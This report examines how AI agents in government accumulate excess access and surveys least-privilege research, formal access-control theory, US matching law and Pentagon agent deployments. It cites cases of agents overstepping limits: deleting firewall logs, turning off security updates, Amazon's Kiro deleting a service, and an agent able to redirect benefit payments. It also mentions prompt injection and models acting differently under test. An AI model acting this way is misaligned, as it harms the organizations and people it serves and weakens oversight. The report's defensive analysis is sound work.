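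Training can make a model less likely to use more access than a task requires. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model on 1,500 tasks to stay within those limits. On 500 new tasks, the rate at which it used more access than necessary fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. They regard such training as a supplement to permission checks, not a replacement, because a trained model can still exceed what a task requires.

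### A test of task-based permissions

Noyan's September 2026 evaluation measured how much access this approach removes and how much work it blocks. It used 600 invented office tasks at a fictitious company with six departments. The tasks came from Noyan's earlier *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, which generated them by machine and, in a separate pass, labeled each with the minimum permissions it required. Human review of 60 tasks closely matched the labels.

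Noyan gave each of the 15 possible permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company, a risk weight of 1, 2 or 3. The system granted a permission only if the department's role allowed it, a classifier predicted that the task needed it, and no company rule prohibited the resulting combination. The classifier was RoBERTa-large, a language model small enough for a company to run itself. Noyan trained it on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100.

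With role limits alone, an agent kept an average of about 11.5 of the 15 permissions. Adding the classifier reduced this to about 2.4. Weighted by risk, role limits removed 27.9% of the access, and the two together removed 84.4%. Both percentages use a baseline in which every agent holds all 15 permissions, so they overstate the benefit for an organization that already uses roles. Measured against role limits alone, the classifier still removed 78.3% of the weighted access. The company's rules on combinations produced no measurable further reduction.

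But the system also withheld at least one necessary permission in 23 of the 100 test tasks. The measure of access removed counts these mistakes as gains, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. Noyan also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model from Anthropic, as an alternative classifier. It withheld a necessary permission in 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 21% and 23% for RoBERTa-large at comparable settings.

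Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for using the system to block access in a real company. The system had to leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they needed, and its average precision (the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed) had to be at least 0.90. None of the settings met both conditions.

Noyan attributes most of the remaining errors to permissions that are too coarse. "Read the database" covers both harmless and highly sensitive records, and this permission accounted for 34% of the risk-weighted excess. A better classifier could not fix that, because it can only grant access to all of the records or none.

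The results are promising, but all of the tasks were legitimate, so the test didn't measure how the classifier responds when an attacker words a request to obtain extra permissions. Noyan expects it to grant too much in that case. The training and test tasks also came from the same six departments, so the classifier may have learned what each department usually needs and might do worse in a new one. No one has run the same test on a government's tasks.

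### Making larger increases harder to obtain

A single set of permissions may be too small for a task that turns out harder than expected. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, an October 2026 proposal, would let an agent's access expand during a task and then shrink back. The agent starts with a small baseline. Its owner sets an outer limit, the "envelope", and the organization's security staff set a "ceiling" of combinations that no agent may hold. Within those limits, the agent can borrow permissions for a fixed time. Borrowing draws on a budget that gradually refills.

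Under the proposal, more powerful permissions have a higher weight and expire sooner. In its example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration (changing settings or other people's access) 9. The maximum loan is 60 minutes divided by the weight, so an agent could borrow read access for an hour but write access for only 20 minutes.

The price also rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. Suppose the ceiling forbids holding three properties together, such as exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data and the ability to send information out. If the agent has *k* of the three, the issuer multiplies the price by 1 ÷ (1 − *k*/3), which is 1.5 for one property and 3 for two. The issuer refuses the third whatever the agent's budget. Each recent request also raises the price of the next, so a burst of requests soon exceeds the budget.

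In a worked example, a coding agent has to repair a program that fails to build. It has already read untrusted text, so reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units of its budget a minute. Write access would add a second property, so reading and writing together would use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. If the agent reads for six minutes, asks for write access only once it has found the fault, and gives everything back six minutes later, it uses 93 units. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would use 240. The agent sees the rates in advance, so it can choose the plan that uses fewer units. If its budget runs out, the issuer withdraws every permission it has borrowed.

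In 2004, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed a similar idea, in which intelligence staff would spend "risk tokens" on access. One token would represent the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance view one document on screen for a day. Later versions for office workers relied on people saving their budgets to avoid an audit. Agents don't fear audits, so the proposal for agents relies on the issuer to enforce the budget.

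Nobody has yet tested elastic least privilege on working agents. The numbers come from a short simulation with parameters chosen to illustrate the model. Agents may ignore the prices or save their budgets by doing the task badly. A budget also limits only how much access an agent holds and for how long, and an agent can disclose a confidential file in seconds.

The proposal could bring back permission creep. If an agent keeps borrowing the same permission, the system suggests that the owner add it to the baseline. It also suggests removing baseline permissions the agent doesn't use, and the owner decides in both cases. But the proposal warns that a series of reasonable additions can leave the agent with too much access, as happened with the benefits agent.

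### Ambiguous tasks and refused work

People often give agents vague instructions, such as "Sort out this claimant's query", that leave it unclear which records the agent will need. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that software can't safely work out the missing details from everything the agent has read, because some of that text may come from an attacker. Follow-up requests make this harder. If the programmer next asks for a summary of issue 745, the system could clear the agent's memory and set new permissions, but the agent would lose useful context. If the system keeps the memory, it has to change the permissions while the memory still contains untrusted text.

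Zhou and Zhang suggest granting access in stages. The agent would first receive limited access to explore, then choose a plan, and then request any further access separately. They also distinguish between information that settles a choice within a grant and permission to widen the grant. For example, the agent can look up the address of a user-approved recipient in a trusted directory, but it cannot add another recipient because of an instruction in a retrieved document. Agencies may find ambiguity easier to manage than most organizations do, because much of their work falls into standard types of case. An agency could write the permissions for each type in advance and leave only unusual requests to a classifier.

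Wrongful refusals are more worrying. If an agency's agents received 1,000 tasks a day and the system made mistakes at the rate in Noyan's test, 230 tasks would lack a permission they needed, and some of those would involve people waiting for money. An agency could sensibly begin by having the system only record what it would have refused, but that doesn't reduce access. It could also have the agent ask a person for the missing permission, but this would bring back many of the requests that roles were meant to avoid, and people approve most such prompts.

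A team would be under pressure to make the classifier grant more access, since only refusals would draw complaints. In Noyan's test, moving from the recommended setting to the loosest one reduced the share of tasks missing a permission they needed from 21% to 16%, but nearly doubled the risk-weighted excess. A change like that would widen access for every later task without anyone approving a new permission.

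The refusal rate will probably fall as classifiers and permission lists improve. Until then, an agency could start by applying task-based limits to powers such as changing bank details, where a mistaken refusal causes a delay but a mistaken grant could let money go to the wrong person.

### Government systems with coarse permissions

An old case system may offer only two permissions, "read" and "read and write", for all of its files. Even if an agency correctly decides that an agent should see only one file, the system cannot enforce that decision. Zhou and Zhang describe the same problem with email. A user allows an agent to send one summary to one person, and the policy records this correctly, but the credential gives the agent general permission to send mail. Because the credential is genuine, the mail service would accept it for any message to anyone.

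One solution is to put the finer check in front of the old system. In the elastic proposal, a credential issuer sits between the agent and existing systems, whose own controls stay the same. An intermediary could hold the case system's broad credential and pass on only the agent's requests about the right claimant. ceLLMate, a system that Christodorescu and colleagues discuss, does something similar for agents that use a web browser. It checks the messages that the browser sends to the website, which identify the action more clearly than clicks and keystrokes do. Agencies could use this approach for older systems that have only a web interface, though they would need information from the developers about what the messages mean.

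An intermediary can limit the agent only if every request goes through it. The elastic proposal describes this as its most demanding assumption. If a tool has its own broad login, or a developer leaves an old password where the agent can find it, the agent can bypass the intermediary. The agency would also have to build and maintain an intermediary for each old system, and replacing the system might sometimes be a better use of the money.

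### What remains after access expires

Expiry prevents an agent from using a permission again, but it can't undo what the agent has already done with it. Zhou and Zhang explain that withdrawing access to a source prevents future reads, but information the agent has stored needs separate controls. If the benefits agent reads wage records on Monday and tax summaries on Tuesday and keeps notes on both, it can combine them on Wednesday, after both permissions have expired.

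Saltzer and Schroeder recognized this problem in 1975 and described a stronger form of protection, "putting strings on information", which keeps some control over data after its release. Their example was a tax advisor who may see a client's income but must not pass it to a firm that prepares mailing lists. They wrote that few systems could do this and that the mechanisms were incomplete.

Some newer designs also account for data an agent has already read. CaMeL and Fides, two of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, track where data came from as an agent uses it and check any restrictions on it before the agent sends anything out. Elastic least privilege uses a simpler method. If an agent has read sensitive data, the issuer treats the agent as still holding that data until the session ends and the system discards the agent's memory, even if the permission expired earlier. This prevents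 an agent from getting around the ceiling by borrowing permissions one after another. The method can't follow data that the agent passes to an unrelated party. It also relies on the system deleting everything at the end of the session, but the benefits agent's case notes would have to be kept because writing them is part of its job.

Separate grants can also together exceed a limit that each one respects. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent with permission to buy one item delegates to two helpers, each with permission to buy one, and together they buy two. A shared record that reserves the item before either helper orders it would prevent this. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists limits on accumulated access among the main unsolved problems.

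Permissions that expired after each task would have removed both of the benefits agent's leftover permissions, but would not necessarily have stopped it from redirecting money. One task might properly require the agent to correct a claimant's bank details and release a held payment, and the system would then grant both powers together. The agent could also redirect money without ever holding both powers at once. On Monday it changes the bank details in response to a false request, and its permission expires. On Tuesday a different task lets it release the payment while the false details are still in the payee register.

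## The view that combined access must be reviewed as a whole

Expiry limits each permission separately, but some researchers argue that officials must also review an agent's permissions together. Two permissions that are harmless on their own can be dangerous when one agent holds both, so an official who checks them one at a time may decide every case correctly and still miss the risk.

This concern can arise without permission creep. Suppose instead that at month 18 the agent is still working through the backlog of bank details, but the agency removed its access to tax summaries as soon as the income comparison ended. The agent now needs all six permissions it holds, so its creep is zero, and a reviewer applying AC-6(7) would find a current reason for each permission. But the agent can still change a claimant's bank details and release that claimant's payment, and a reviewer would catch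 this only with a rule about holding those two permissions together.

A rule of this kind is harder on an agency than removing unused permissions. The agency loses nothing by removing a permission that no one needs, but under this rule it would have to stop useful work, give half of it to someone else, or limit how the agent uses the two powers together.

### Predicting where a right can spread

Anyone who can see all the permissions can easily check whether a dangerous combination exists today. But *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) showed that no general method can determine whether one could arise later.

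An access matrix is a table of a system's permissions. Each row is a subject, such as a user or a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file. The cell where they meet lists the subject's rights over that object. The benefits agent would be one row, with its six permissions spread over the columns for five systems.

Commands change the matrix. A command first checks that certain rights are present and then carries out a fixed series of basic operations. The six basic operations are entering or deleting a right in a cell, and creating or destroying a subject or an object. For example, a command for sharing a file might check that one user owns the file and then enter "read" in another user's cell for that file.

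In this model, a command leaks a right if it enters the right in a cell that didn't already contain it. A starting matrix is unsafe for a right if some series of commands can lead to such a leak, and otherwise safe. Every act of sharing is a leak in this sense, so a leak is not always bad. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest deleting from the matrix any subjects the owner trusts not to pass the right on, then testing what the others could do.

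The benefits agent's dangerous pair of permissions fits this definition. We can add a right called "redirect" and a command that grants it to any subject able both to change bank details and to release payments. Asking whether any agent could ever hold both permissions is then the same as asking whether "redirect" can leak.

The proof that no general method exists uses Turing machines, simple mathematical models of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Harrison and colleagues show how to imitate any such machine with a protection system. Each square of the tape becomes a subject, the symbol on it becomes a right that the subject holds over itself, and each move of the machine becomes a command. The system leaks a certain right exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it will reach that state, so no algorithm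 can determine safety for every protection system. Harrison and colleagues add that the question can be undecidable even for a single, fixed set of commands.

Restricted systems are more manageable. Purdue University's lecture slides, *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, list several cases, including later results on systems that only add rights. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Foundational Results* adds a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year as the original paper.

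| Restriction on the system | Can an algorithm always decide safety? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Each command performs only one operation | Yes, though probably slowly if the commands are part of the question |
| No command creates a subject or an object | Yes, but probably in exponential time |
| Nothing is ever removed, and each command checks at most one right | Yes |
| Nothing is ever removed, and commands may check two rights | No |
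| Jones, Lipton and Snyder's specific system | Yes, in time proportional to the system's size |

The "redirect" command checks two rights, so the easier of the two add-only cases does not cover it.

Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in the 1976 proofs. One was the assumption that deletions never matter when each command performs a single operation. They corrected the proof, and the main result stands. They also distinguished six versions of "safety", which differ, for example, in whether they concern a right in general or one subject's right over one object.

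Harrison and colleagues warn that their theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is safe. They compare the problem to checking a programming language's grammar for ambiguity. No test works for every grammar, but designers can choose a kind that they know how to test. An agency could similarly bar agents from creating accounts, starting other agents or granting permissions.

The theory has a more serious limitation for permission creep. Trusted officials granted every one of the benefits agent's permissions. If the test leaves those officials out and agents can't grant anything, no right can leak, so the agent's starting position counts as safe. The 1976 definition was designed to detect rights that spread without the owner's agreement, and in this case the owners agreed each time. A formal guarantee about what agents can do to the matrix would therefore also need a rule about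 what officials can do to it.

### Rules that depend on earlier access

Accountants have long had such a rule, called separation of duties. David Clark and David Wilson brought it into computer security theory in a 1987 paper that contrasted commercial needs with military ones. They argued that businesses worry less about secrecy than about fraud and error. In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, Brewer and Nash describe Clark and Wilson's model as a set of rules, based on commercial data processing, for keeping data correct.

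One of these rules controls access through triples of a user, a program and the data that the program may handle for that user. A clerk, for example, receives the right to use the invoice program on the accounts rather than a general right to write in them. Clark and Wilson also require someone to review the full list of triples together and certify that it keeps conflicting duties separate.

Triples could make the benefits agent's two powers much less dangerous. The backlog came from a bank merger, so the agent might only need to replace old account numbers with the new ones the merged bank has supplied. If it could change bank details only through a program that did this, it could clear the backlog and release payments without being able to choose where the money went.

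If the agent needs to edit bank details freely, the agency can let it hold both powers but forbid it to use both on the same payment. Specialists call this dynamic separation of duty, because what a person may do depends on who did the earlier steps. Nash and Poland give an example from commercial practice and report that it can run efficiently, although the mechanisms in the US government's computer security criteria of the time could not enforce it by themselves. Under such a rule, the benefits agent could correct one claimant's details and release another's payment, but the payment system would not let it do both for the same claimant. The rule would also work if the two steps happened on different days under separate permissions, as long as the record of the first step was kept after its permission expired.

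Brewer and Nash's own model, from 1989, applies the same idea to information. Their example is a market analyst who advises companies and must not use one client's secrets to help a competitor. The system groups all the files about one company into a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies into a "conflict of interest class". A new analyst may open any dataset. Once she has opened Oil Company A's, she can no longer open Oil Company B's, but she can still open a bank's. In each class, she can only ever see the dataset she opened first. Stock Exchange requirements of this kind had the force of law in Britain.

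Enforcing this requires a record of who has opened what. Brewer and Nash show that a fixed list of clearances is a poor substitute. With three classes of three companies each, an administrator would have to define 27 permitted combinations (3 × 3 × 3) and assign each analyst one in advance. If an analyst fell ill, the administrator could not tell from the list whether a colleague could safely take over, because it records what the colleague may open, not what they have already opened. Most access reviews of agents have the same gap, since they examine current permissions rather than past access.

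Brewer and Nash also insist that the rule apply to human users, not to each pairing of a user and a program. Otherwise an analyst could open two competitors' files by using two programs. An agency would have to be equally careful about what it counted as one party, because if each agent had its own access history, a team whose agent had reached the limit could start another.

The second half of the model, which restricts writing, fits agents badly. Two analysts can defeat the wall between them if one copies an oil company's secrets into a bank's file that the other may read. Brewer and Nash therefore allow an analyst to write in a dataset only if she can't read confidential information in any other. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, objects that this is very restrictive, since a user can write to only one object, and only early in the system's life. Kessler's alternative lets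 the conflicts change as information moves, adding walls where they become necessary. If each agency's records count as a dataset, the original rule would forbid the benefits agent's main job, which is to read wage records at the tax agency and write the result in a case file. An agency could adopt the model's memory of past access without its restriction on writing, but it would then have to accept that information can travel through the agent's notes.

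### Approval power and influence over other agents

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) extends these ideas to agents. It formally defines semantic privilege escalation as a sequence of actions that are each authorized but whose combined effect exceeds the intended scope.

Applying the definition requires knowing the intended scope of the whole sequence. In the benefits agent's case, each system owner recorded a reason for one permission, but nobody recorded the agent's overall purpose, so a monitor would have nothing to compare the agent's actions with. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests threats that build up across sessions, as the benefits agent's powers did, so there is little evidence on how well existing defenses would detect them.

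*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) considers how an agent can affect the access and actions of others. An agent that cannot open a sensitive file may still have the authority to approve someone else's access to it, which Parisel calls gatekeeping. An agent may also influence what other agents do. A review of only the agent's own permissions can miss both.

Parisel treats one agent as able to influence another if it can write something the other reads. Two agents that can exchange messages count as able to influence each other, even if instructions officially go only one way, because a reply can also carry instructions. To keep the analysis manageable, Parisel counts only links above a chosen level of impact. An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything it can do itself, plus everything the agents it can influence, directly or through others, can do.

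A system satisfies "least autonomy" if it meets three conditions:

- No agent's effective autonomy contains two actions that are too far apart in the organization, given how sensitive the resources are.
- Policy explicitly permits every link of influence that counts.
- No agent influences another agent whose access it approves, or one that approves its own access, and no influence connects areas that policy keeps separate.

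Parisel calls a breach of the third condition collusion, but it requires no intent. It marks an arrangement that somebody should review.

The distance in the first condition is *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1), where *D* is the depth in the organization chart of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the top at 0. *F* ranges from 1 to 2 and rises with sensitivity. In Parisel's invented company, the distance between two sensitive resources in finance and engineering is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. The limit for one agent is 0.5.

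The measure flags the benefits agent but doesn't single out its most dangerous pair of permissions. If the government is at the top of the chart, the agencies are one level down, and every system is sensitive enough for an *F* of 1.75, then two permissions at different agencies are 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875 apart, which exceeds the limit. The agent's six permissions make 15 pairs, and the nine that span two agencies all get this score. The pair that lets the agent redirect money therefore scores the same as the pair that lets it read a case file and a wage record. If the payee register and the payment system belonged to the same agency, the dangerous pair would score only 0.22 and pass. A separate check for agents that can approve their own access might still catch it, but only if someone had recorded how the two powers were related. Parisel acknowledges that the formula measures distance, not the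 severity of an action, and leaves severity to future work.

Influence is the more useful part of the theory. Suppose the agency separates duties by having one agent manage bank details and another release payments. The second agent reads the payee register to see where to send money, so the first can influence it. The first agent's effective autonomy may therefore still include releasing payments, and separating duties, the standard accounting remedy, could fail under Parisel's conditions. Forbidding the arrangement for this reason seems too strict, because payment clerks also rely on records their colleagues keep. But the first agent's influence is a good reason to have the second check any recent change of bank details against another source before it pays.

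Parisel's analysis is a snapshot, so it doesn't represent time, the stage a piece of work has reached, or delays in removing access. It also depends on accurate lists of resources, permissions and approval powers, and has so far been demonstrated only on the invented company.

### A law that already reviews combinations

US law has required agencies to review some combinations of records since the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988. Agencies were already comparing records by 1977, when the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare checked the federal payroll against welfare records to find employees receiving improper payments, according to Ortiz's 2022 report for the Congressional Research Service, *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act*. The government had a reason to keep each set of records, but comparing them exposed people to consequences that neither set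 could have produced alone.

The U.S. Code defines a matching program as "any computerized comparison" of two or more automated systems of records for certain purposes, mainly checking whether people are eligible for federal benefits and recovering payments or debts under benefit programs. The definition can also include comparisons with records from outside the federal government and comparisons of federal personnel or payroll records.

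Agencies must sign a written agreement before they run such a program. Each participating agency has a Data Integrity Board, which approves the agreement and oversees the matching. The agencies must also estimate costs and benefits, notify the people concerned, and verify a result before using it to cut off anyone's payments. Those people can contest the result. Ortiz notes that the Act doesn't itself authorize any matching, so the agencies need separate legal authority to exchange the records.

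The time limits come close to a rule against permission creep. Under the text the U.S. Congress passed in 1988, an agreement takes effect no sooner than 30 days after a copy goes to congressional committees, and it lasts at most 18 months. The board can then renew it without further review for up to one more year, but only if the program will continue "without any change" and each party certifies that it has complied with the agreement. Agencies therefore can't add a new source of data and rely on the old approval. Few access reviews for agents work this way. They usually check a permission the same way even if everything around it has changed.

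Whether the Act applies to an agent depends on what it does with the records. The benefits agent compares claimants' reported earnings with wage records at another agency to verify their claims. If the benefit is federal and both agencies look up their records by name or number, this appears to fit the definition. It probably doesn't matter that the agent handles one claim at a time, because Ortiz counts "front-end verification", the checking of individual applicants, as a method of computer matching. A language model's comparison also seems to be "computerized".

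The Act doesn't cover manual matching, so it doesn't apply to a caseworker who opens both records and compares them herself. It is less clear whether it applies to an agent that fetches the two records and leaves the comparison to her. Coverage also depends on purpose, which is easier to establish for a planned exchange of files than for an agent that reads a wage record to write a letter in the morning and to check a claim in the afternoon. Even before agencies had agents, the Government Accountability Office found that they disagreed about the Act's scope, and partly blamed unclear guidance from OMB.

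The Act's exemptions are broad, covering matches for statistics and research, some law enforcement investigations, tax administration, foreign counterintelligence and background checks for security clearances. An agency may also match records across its own systems without following the Act's procedures, unless it aims to take action against federal personnel. An agent could gain much of its access inside one agency under that exemption. A 2025 executive order against information silos also encourages agencies to share more.

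Even where the Act applies, it would not stop the benefits agent from redirecting money, because changing bank details and releasing a payment do not involve comparing records. The Act is still a useful precedent because it shows that Congress has been willing to make agencies review the combination itself, and that the agencies on both sides can each have a body responsible for that review.

### Counting the combinations

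A skeptic could reply that nobody has time to review combinations, because their number grows much faster than the number of permissions. An agent with *p* permissions has *p*(*p* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs and 2^*p* − *p* − 1 combinations of two or more.

| Permissions held | Pairs | Groups of three | All combinations of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 20 | 57 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,555 |
| 40 | 780 | 9,880 | about 1.1 trillion |

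An agency with 50 agents holding 40 permissions each would have 39,000 pairs of permissions within single agents. Pairs that span two agents are far more numerous, with a maximum that Parisel puts at *n*(*n* − 1)*m*² for *n* agents with *m* permissions each, or 3.92 million here.

A computer can go through a few million pairs quickly. The limit is human judgment, because somebody has to decide which pairs are dangerous, and most of them aren't. The agency can decide this by kind of permission instead of agent by agent. If its staff sorted the 40 permissions into eight kinds, such as reading personal records, changing payment details and moving money, they would have 28 pairs of different kinds to consider. If they forbade 12 of those pairs, software could check all 50 agents with 600 lookups, and people would need to examine only the matches.

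The list is even more useful when someone requests a new permission. In month 17, the head of payment operations would have created five new pairs by letting the benefits agent release payments. A list with one entry for "change bank details and release payments" would have flagged the pair that mattered. For this to work across agencies, the software would need a record of the agent's account in the payee register, which would require some kind of shared register of agents.

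Noyan's test of task-based permissions is weak evidence against such lists. The company's rules on combinations removed no measurable amount of access beyond what the classifier had already removed, but the test measured how much access the agents lost. A rule that blocks only one disastrous pair would score close to zero on that measure.

A list of forbidden pairs misses some dangers that a fuller review could find. Three permissions may be dangerous together even if any two of them are acceptable, which is why the elastic proposal's ceiling can forbid a set of three properties. Adding a few groups of three to the list would take little work. A broad "administrator" permission may contain both halves of a forbidden pair but appear in the records as a single item, so the agency has to break such permissions down before checking them. If two agents hold one half each, checking either agent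 alone would not reveal the pair.

Risky combinations of information are harder to list than risky combinations of powers. A rule against holding two permissions together can keep an agent from reading two databases at once, but it can't easily account for how much a particular mix of records will reveal. NIST's specialists still treat the sensitivity of aggregated data as an open question.

A list also can't include a danger that nobody has thought of. The engineers at Tymshare probably wouldn't have listed their compiler's two routine powers as a forbidden pair before the compiler overwrote the billing file. Agencies know much more about payment fraud than those engineers knew about confused deputies, so a list should work best for payments. It will be weakest for new uses of agents, where officials have the least experience with what goes wrong.

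## Whether agents should have wide access at all

Some security agencies think officials' limited experience with new uses of agents is reason enough to keep agents out of sensitive systems for now. Other officials think agents are useful mainly because they can work across systems, and that keeping them out also has drawbacks. The choice affects permission creep because an agent confined to one unimportant system has little access to accumulate.

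The US government is divided on whether agents should have wide access. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, co-wrote the main guidance in favor of restraint. The guidance came out less than two months after the department let three million people build their own agents.

### The case for restraint

In joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies advise organizations never to give agents "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". For repetitive work, they suggest considering other solutions too, including dropping a process that has little value. The agencies are from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CISA (2026), the US civilian agency for cyber security,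 announced the guidance on May 1.

Taken literally, this advice would have ruled out the benefits agent from the start, because its first permission was to read claimants' case files.

The agencies first cite the risk that an attacker can hide instructions in an email or document that the agent's language model reads, a technique called prompt injection. Every tool or data source that an organization connects gives attackers another way in. Agents can also do harm without an attack. An agent told to keep a server running as much as possible might turn off security updates because they require restarts.

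The agencies believe testing can't yet rule out such behavior. Models may act differently when they are being tested, and small changes in wording can change the results of existing tests. An organization therefore can't know in advance that an agent will use wide access well, and it should limit the damage the agent could do if it doesn't.

In the agencies' procurement scenario, described earlier, the organization gave its agent broad access "to reduce friction". The tool the attacker compromised was low-risk by itself. The damage was large because the agent could alter contracts and approve payments, and because other agents trusted it. If the agent had only been able to read contracts and draft messages to suppliers, the same attack might have produced a misleading message but no payment.

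Another of their scenarios needs no outside attacker. An organization gives an agent wide write access so it can install security patches. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs.

Both scenarios are invented, but there are reports of similar accidents. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* recounts a case, first reported by the Financial Times, in which an Amazon agent called Kiro purportedly decided that the best way to upgrade a service was to delete it and start again. It didn't need anyone's permission to do this, and the outage lasted 13 hours.

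The agencies want organizations to put containment ahead of efficiency only until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. Meanwhile, organizations can widen an agent's access in phases, using evaluations to decide when to expand or reduce it. The guidance does not explain how to tell when the methods have matured.

Privacy advocates would limit access even if every system were secure, because they argue that keeping records apart protects the people the records describe. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, makes this case in *Pitfalls of Trump’s Info Silo Executive Order Compromise Privacy*, written about six months after a March 2025 order on data sharing. The analysis concerns officials' access, but the argument also applies to agents. People give information to an agency for one purpose, and data use agreements record why another agency wants it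 and what that agency may do with it. If officials can get the data just by asking, nobody has to justify the new use.

In one of POGO's examples, the Internal Revenue Service agreed to give taxpayer information to immigration authorities, although its own lawyers had advised that this was likely to violate privacy law. A federal judge temporarily stopped the federal health department from sharing Medicaid data from 20 states with the Department of Homeland Security. POGO also reports that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency copied the Social Security information of more than 300 million Americans to a separate cloud server.

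POGO accepts that keeping records separate causes real problems, and it wants Congress to deal with them through better data, newer systems and a stronger Privacy Act. An agent with access to several agencies' records would make POGO's concern more pressing, because an official could put old records to a new use without first building a combined database.

### The case for breadth

Supporters of wide access argue that an agent is of little use if it can't reach the data. Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer, made this argument to a House subcommittee in May 2026 (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*). His example was Project Maven, which began in 2017 to find threats in drone video automatically. By his account, good computer vision models achieved little while analysts were "swiveling between eight disconnected screens", so the project's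 engineers studied how analysts worked and built tools to fit. Stanley credits the department's AI and data systems with cutting the time to coordinate targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. But Maven is a large program with its own engineers, so its results are weak evidence of what an agent built by an office worker could do with the same data.

In GovCIO's *Pentagon Officials Say Agentic AI Success Hinges on Data Integration*, Colonel Richard Becker of Army intelligence calls for one network that holds all the data securely, instead of separate networks for each classification level and group of partners. He says banks already do this.

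Separate records can also hide fraud. A claimant may report no earnings to a benefits agency while an employer reports that person's wages to the tax agency, and neither record looks wrong until someone compares them. This is the reasoning behind Executive Order 14243, the White House's *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos* (2025), which President Trump signed on March 20. It requires agency heads to give designated federal officials "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records, data and IT systems for finding waste, fraud and abuse. Agencies had 30 days to rescind or change guidance that hindered sharing. The order also calls for "unfettered access" to data from state programs that receive federal money, including data in outside companies' databases.

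The order applies only as far as the law allows, so it does not override statutes such as the Computer Matching Act. It also doesn't mention agents. It gives officials access for a particular purpose, which is narrower than giving software standing access for any purpose, though an official with that access might well want an agent to do the searching. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 6749* (2025), a bill introduced in December, would write the order into statute.

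Delay also has drawbacks. In GovCIO's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*, Stanley says that an authorization to operate (ATO) can take as long as two years, by which time the software or model is out of date. His office is testing whether AI agents can do some of the paperwork. He would rather field a system that is 80% ready, find out what is broken and fix it. Breaking Defense reported that his colleague Andrew Mapes told a symposium the military can't take five to ten years to adopt new technology, because its adversaries could overtake it. These are good arguments for quicker decisions, but an agency can decide quickly and still give an agent only narrow access.

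Some officials say they no longer have the staff to do the work by hand. Jacob Glassman, a senior Pentagon research official, said the department lost some "really, really good people" through a resignation program, while the war with Iran added to the workload. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, he describes telling a short-handed team to use the department's AI platform for a report it had to produce for Congress. About a week later, the team said the report was its best in five years.

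Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, argued at an event in October 2026 that agencies no longer have the resources to keep a person involved in every AI task, so agents should do the work and report back (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). But he also wants agents to have "minimal privileges, minimal role", and would let them run alone only on networks that the agency has analyzed and continuously monitors. Ajay Phogat, a Customs and Border Protection official who spoke at the same event, wants to keep people in the loop.

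Staff cuts are therefore a better argument for giving agents autonomy than for giving them wide access. If anything, an agency that can't spare people to watch its agents has more reason to limit their access.

### GenAI.mil and its Agent Designer

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has given its whole workforce access to agents. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a website where staff could use a version of Google's Gemini for unclassified work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told every member of the department to make AI part of their daily work, according to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

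Agent Designer followed on March 10, 2026. It lets users without programming skills describe a task in ordinary language, then builds an agent to do it. According to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, these agents can carry out multi-step tasks, take in data from various sources and be shared with a team. Google's Jim Kelly gives modest examples of what an agent might do, such as drafting the background reading for a meeting or breaking a large project into a checklist (Kelly (2026), in *Gemini for Government*).

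A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense in April that staff had built more than 103,000 agents in less than five weeks. Staff had used the agents in over 1.1 million sessions and were averaging about 180,000 a week. A session is one person using one agent once, so the average agent had run about 11 times and was running fewer than twice a week. Popular agents can account for thousands of sessions a week, which suggests that many of the others were hardly used.

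The agents have an authorization to operate at Impact Level 5, which Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, describes as the highest authorization for environments that hold sensitive unclassified data. It covers the kind of data the platform may handle but does not settle which databases a particular agent may query. At least on paper, it also conflicts with the Five Eyes guidance, which recommends agents only for non-sensitive tasks. Many of the agents' tasks, such as drafting a checklist, would satisfy both.

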